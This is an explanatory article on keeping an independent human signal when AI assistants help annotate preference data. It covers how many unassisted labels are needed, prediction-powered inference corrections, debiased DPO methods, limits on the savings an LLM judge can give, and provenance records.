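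The standard also determines how to interpret agreement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* notes that agreement between annotators is a reasonable check when they are extending the designers' judgment or reporting facts, but not when they represent a population whose members may disagree. If assistance raises agreement on the deadline, annotators may be making fewer mistakes, or they may be copying the same one. Higher agreement on the tone may mean the developer is losing the views it set out to collect.

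Labels don't carry the public's authority just because people recorded them. The paper argues that the annotators need to be a random or representative sample of the population, and that the developer must have agreed to give them this role. A few contractors chosen because they agree with the researchers don't meet the first condition, whether or not a model assists them.

Many preference labels mix these purposes, since "A is better" can refer to accuracy, company policy and taste at once. The paper recommends separating them and designing an annotation process for each. For the two replies, a developer could show the assistant's critique to annotators who check the facts, and ask a representative group which tone they prefer without showing them the model's opinion.

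## Keeping an independent human signal

Developers can limit the feedback loop by having people label some items without the assistant, using those labels to correct the rest, and recording where every label came from. These steps don't change what annotators see on assisted items.

### How many unassisted labels are enough

In the averaging model, the trained model's deviation from the annotators' own judgment settles at b/(1 − w), where b is the learner bias and w the model weight. To keep it at or below a limit L, w can be at most 1 − b/L. Since w is reliance a multiplied by the assisted share, the unassisted share must be at least

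1 − (1 − b/L)/a.

Suppose training adds 2 points a round on a 100-point scale, reliance is 0.8, and the developer will tolerate a deviation of 4 points. Then w can be at most 0.5, so at most 62.5% of the labels can be assisted (0.5/0.8). In a round of 20,000 labels, people must produce at least 7,500 without the assistant. The table gives the required share for other limits.

| Largest acceptable deviation | Unassisted share needed, reliance 0.8 | Unassisted share needed, reliance 0.5 |
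|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0% | 0% |
| 5 points | 25% | 0% |
| 4 points | 37.5% | 0% |
| 3 points | 58% | 33% |
| 2 points | 100% | 100% |

No share of unassisted labels brings the deviation below 2 points, because training adds that much even to purely human labels.

The developer has to measure both reliance (a) and learner bias (b). Randomly assigned verdicts give an estimate of a. To estimate b, the developer can compare the model's average score on new items with the average label those items get from the same mix of assisted and unassisted work. Leaving a margin makes sense because the estimate of b may be too low. If b is really 3 points, a project planned for a deviation of 4 points ends at 6.

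A developer who can't afford 7,500 unassisted labels could collect 2,000 and give each one 5.4 times the weight of an assisted label in training, so that unassisted labels still make up 37.5% of the total weight. This weighting increases random error. If all labels are equally noisy, an average over the weighted set is only as precise as an average over about 10,900 equally weighted labels.

### Why the sample must be random

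Saving the unassisted labels for hard items, where the assistant seems most likely to be wrong, can increase the average deviation. Suppose people label all hard items, 37.5% of the total, without the assistant and all easy items with it. If the model learns the two kinds of item separately, w is 0 for hard items and 0.8 for easy ones, so the deviation settles at 2 points on hard items and 10 on easy ones. The average is 7 points, compared with 4 under the earlier plan, which used the same number of unassisted labels.

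Choosing hard items by the assistant's low confidence would also miss its confident mistakes.

As a compromise, the developer can sample hard items more heavily while giving every item some known chance of an unassisted label. If some type of item has no chance of selection, the labels contain no direct evidence about the assistant's errors on it. If the chance is 50% for hard items and 10% for the rest, the developer counts each label on a hard item twice and each of the others ten times. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) reviews statistical corrections that work with samples of this kind.

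### Correcting many model labels with a few human ones

A small random sample can also correct a much larger set that a model labelled alone. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for this. To estimate an average, the developer needs N items with only the model's labels f, and n other items with both the model's labels and human labels Y. The estimate is

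average of f over the N items − average of (f − Y) over the n items.

The second term measures how far the model's labels are too high or too low. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this error measure the "rectifier".

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a chatbot's answers people would call helpful. A model labels 70% of 10,000 answers helpful. On another 400 answers, drawn at random from the same source, the model labels 284 (71%) helpful, while people working without the model label 240 (60%) helpful. The rectifier is the difference, 11 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 11 = 59%.

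The margin of error for a 95% confidence interval is

1.96 × √(variance of (f − Y)/n + variance of f/N).

In this example, the model's labels differ from people's labels on 68 of the 400 answers. Only the model labels 56 of these "helpful", and only the people label the other 12 "helpful". The corrected estimate then has a margin of 4.0 points. The 400 human labels alone would give 60% with a margin of 4.8 points. The model's labels alone would give 70% with a margin of 0.9 points, which is very precise but wrong. To match the 4.0-point margin without a model, the developer would need about 577 human labels instead of 400.

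The interval remains valid however bad the model is, but a bad model can make it wider than human labels alone would. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by choosing how much weight to give the model's labels, from none to full. In the example, the best weight is about 0.67, which reduces the margin to 3.7 points. Song and colleagues cite a proof that, with small samples, even *PPI++* can do slightly worse than human labels alone if the model's labels are nearly uninformative.

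The method also requires that the model did not learn from the labels used to correct it, because its errors on those items would otherwise be unusually small. This is easy to get wrong in a labelling loop, where the unassisted labels from one round may train the assistant for the next. The developer can set some labels aside for correction only. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) uses labels more efficiently when the same small set must serve for both training and correction. It divides the labels into parts and corrects the predictions for each part with a model trained on the others.

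Some developers try to correct a judge without using human labels by removing a known bias, such as a preference for long answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that this helps only if people don't share the preference. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human ratings, longer summaries got higher human ratings (a correlation of 0.79), and correcting for length made it harder to find the best ones. Developers therefore need human labels to determine whether a preference is a bias.

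### Correcting preference training

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same idea to training. Their first method, Debiased Direct Preference Optimization (DDPO), modifies DPO. Ordinary DPO minimizes a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits the preference labels. DDPO uses

loss on the N AI labels − (loss on AI labels for n other pairs − loss on human labels for the same n pairs).

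If the AI judge favours long answers, that bias affects both the first term and the second, and the two effects roughly cancel, so the human labels determine how much length should count. When a different language model wrote the human-labelled answers, DDPO also reweights those pairs to resemble the AI-labelled ones.

Unlike DPO, the second method, Debiased Identity Preference Optimization (DIPO), does not assume the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. The model being trained writes new answers, and the AI judge estimates how often people would prefer them to the starting model's answers. DIPO then subtracts the judge's average error on the human-labelled pairs, giving more weight to pairs the current model would be likely to produce. As training changes the model, fewer of these pairs resemble its answers, so the correction is based on less evidence.

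In most of their tests, Xia and colleagues created "AI" labels by randomly reversing 40% of the original preferences, then restored the original label on a random 20% of pairs. The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat a reference answer in the less random of two text-generation settings. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in the first two tests. In the third, a small Qwen model supplied the "AI" labels, and Qwen3-30B both supplied the "human" labels and judged the answers.

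| Test | DPO on mixed labels | DDPO | DPO on all original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, random errors | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, random errors | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, errors of a small model | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

DDPO closed about 90% of the gap between training on mixed labels and training on fully correct ones when the errors were random, and 60% when they came from a real model. The second result is more relevant to the labelling loop, because an assistant's errors follow patterns that the trained model can learn. But in that test, the same model defined the correct preferences and judged the result.

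DIPO also beat its uncorrected counterpart in all the tests, but by less. On summaries, it won 71.7% of comparisons, against 66.2% without the correction and 73.1% for another uncorrected method. Giving the human labels extra weight raised DIPO's result to 77.6%. Xia and colleagues did not report training on the restored 20% of labels alone, so the experiments don't show how much the corrected AI labels added to the human ones.

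### When the small set was itself assisted

All these corrections assume that the small set records what people think without the model. Suppose the 400 helpfulness labels came from annotators who saw the model's verdict and copied it 70% of the time. On average, only about 20 of the 68 disagreements would remain. The rectifier would shrink from 11 points to 3.3, so the corrected estimate would be 66.7% instead of 59%.

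The margin of error would also shrink, from 4.0 points to 2.4, because the model and the annotators would appear to agree more. The interval would run from about 64% to 69% and exclude the right answer. In general, with reliance a, the correction leaves a fraction a of the model's bias in place and makes the estimate look more precise. If annotators copied every verdict, the rectifier would be zero and the developer would conclude that the model needed no correction.

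DDPO fails in the same way. Its correction comes only from pairs where the human and AI labels differ, so at a reliance of 1 it becomes ordinary DPO on the AI's labels.

Researchers cannot detect this problem from the calculation. Song and colleagues describe the general case, in which a model's errors look smaller on the labelled items than elsewhere, so the correction is too small. They consider the assumptions about sampling and independence largely untestable from the data, and advise researchers to justify them by the study's design. For a labelling project, this means keeping evidence that the annotators who labelled the small set had no access to the assistant or any other chatbot. Recruiting some people who have never worked with the assistant also helps, since experienced annotators may have adopted its judgment.

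### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that even with a correct procedure, a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half. Adding more of the judge's labels doesn't change this limit.

The theorem assumes that people and the judge each give every answer one of two scores, such as right or wrong, and that the human scores are correct. It also assumes that the human-scored items are an independent random sample and that the correction is unbiased. A slightly weaker version of the result holds when the judge can give intermediate scores.

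The number of human labels a judge can save depends on the correlation ρ between its scores and the human ones. Even with unlimited judge labels, n human labels are worth at most n/(1 − ρ²) human labels alone. Suppose a model and a judge each answer 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly and, in the best case, never make a mistake on the same question. The judge then marks all 100 of the model's errors as wrong, but it also marks 100 right answers as wrong because it answered those questions incorrectly itself. Here ρ² is 0.44, so 400 human labels are worth at most 720.

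Shared errors reduce the saving further, because the judge marks them as right. With the error correlation of 0.56 found for GPT, Claude and Grok, the same 400 labels would be equivalent to only about 470.

Dorner and colleagues also tested this on MMLU and MT-Bench. They found that the number of labels needed fell by more than half only when leading models of the time judged much weaker ones. Judges have improved since, but so have the models they evaluate, and the limit depends on whether the judge is more accurate than the model it evaluates.

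A judge can reduce the need for human labels more when it is more capable than the tested model, or when the outcome is less predictable. If two models each win half of their comparisons and the judge agrees with people 90% of the time, the correlation ρ is 0.8, and using the judge can cut the number of human labels needed by a factor of up to 2.8.

Using the judge without correction can be much worse than paying for the extra labels. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Models A and B both get those 80 right, and A gets 5 more right while B gets 10 more. The judge marks the models wrong where they improved on its answers and right where they repeated its mistakes, so A scores 95 and B scores 90, although B is better. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens when the questions have two possible answers and every tested model is right on all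 the questions the judge gets right.

### When adding human data doesn't help

Human data can dilute a model's influence without restoring the judgment the developer wants. Ferbach and colleagues analyzed models that retrain on the outputs people pick. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, extend that analysis by adding malicious users who pick outputs that ordinary users dislike.

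In their theory, retraining still moves the model towards what ordinary users want if malicious users' scores are positively correlated with ordinary users' scores. If the correlation is negative, this is not guaranteed, even when real data is mixed in.

In the main experiment, an image generator repeatedly produced 50,000 small CIFAR-10-style pictures and retrained on the 25,000 that simulated users selected. These users ranked the ten classes of picture, with airplanes first and cars second. When their preferences were left unaltered, the generator made more and more airplanes. When an attack reversed a well-chosen 20% of the preferences, it mostly made pictures from the least popular classes. Reversing a random 20% did less damage, and the generator still made a reasonable share of pictures from the popular classes.

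Wei and Zhang then mixed real photos into the training data in varying proportions. This moved the generator's output closer to the mix of classes in the real photos, but not closer to the classes users preferred. They conclude that a limited amount of real data does not protect against this kind of selection.

The photos couldn't correct the preferences because they contained no information about what users like. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of airplanes and trucks regardless of which users prefer. Similarly, adding human-written answers to a language model's training data might preserve some variety in its style, but a reward model wouldn't learn from them that the insecure file-path function is the worse choice. The developer needs people to judge such pairs without the model's help.

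The experiment exaggerates the danger for an ordinary project, because an assistant isn't an attacker and its scores usually correlate positively with human preferences overall. But the correlation could still be negative for some kinds of items, such as code whose flaw makes it look simpler.

### Recording which model helped

A developer can correct or remove assisted labels only if it knows which ones they are. For each label, it can record whether the annotator saw an assistant's output, the assistant's name and version, and the output itself. These records also give the share of labels that were assisted, which is one of the two numbers needed to calculate w. If one version is later found to miss flaws in file-path checks, the developer can find the labels made with that version and have people redo the ones that involve such checks.

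Saving the output matters because providers may change or retire a model without notice, as Dietz and colleagues note. The version name may then refer to a model that nobody can run again.

Such records cost little compared with the labels, but they don't capture annotators' secret use of chatbots. An assistant's name also doesn't show which other models' output it was trained on. An unassisted label from someone who has used the assistant for months looks the same as one from a newcomer, unless the developer also records each annotator's history with the assistant.

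### Keeping related models out of the test set

A stricter rule bars any model related to the tested one from drafting, selecting or checking the test labels. This removes the most direct advantage a model can gain from its own output, but it means paying people to do all the work. To measure a score of about 80% with a margin of 2 points, a developer needs about 1,540 labels. At five minutes per label, judging each item once takes about 128 hours.

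The developer also has to renew the test set, because its scores become less informative if the developer repeatedly uses them to choose between versions or if the questions leak into training data. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a trusted organization keep some of the test hidden, and that researchers regularly collect human labels on new topics. A lower score on the new topics would suggest that the model had memorized the old ones.

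Keeping human experts' grading criteria secret doesn't help if a language model can come up with much the same list. Dietz and colleagues propose testing this by having a model guess the criteria and checking how much the systems' rankings change when the guesses replace the real criteria. If the rankings hardly change, developers could tune their systems to the guessed criteria without seeing the real ones.

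### Using another developer's assistant

A developer can give annotators an assistant from another company so that the model being trained does not directly advise the people who label its data. The developer then has to send that company unreleased prompts and answers, and the assistant may know less about the task.

Using an outside assistant changes which error enters the labels, but it doesn't lower w, because annotators may copy that assistant just as often. If the outside assistant stays the same and deviates from the annotators' judgment by e, the trained model's deviation settles at w × e + b. With w = 0.8 and b = 2 points, it settles at 6 points if the outside assistant is off by 5 points, and at 14 if it is off by 15. It would settle at 10 if the developer's own model were the assistant.

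The outside assistant is therefore better only if its deviation is below b/(1 − w), which is 10 points here. Its error also never fades, because the same assistant reintroduces it every round.

The two companies' models may also share many of their errors. The developer again needs a random sample of unassisted labels to measure how far an outside assistant deviates from people's own judgment.
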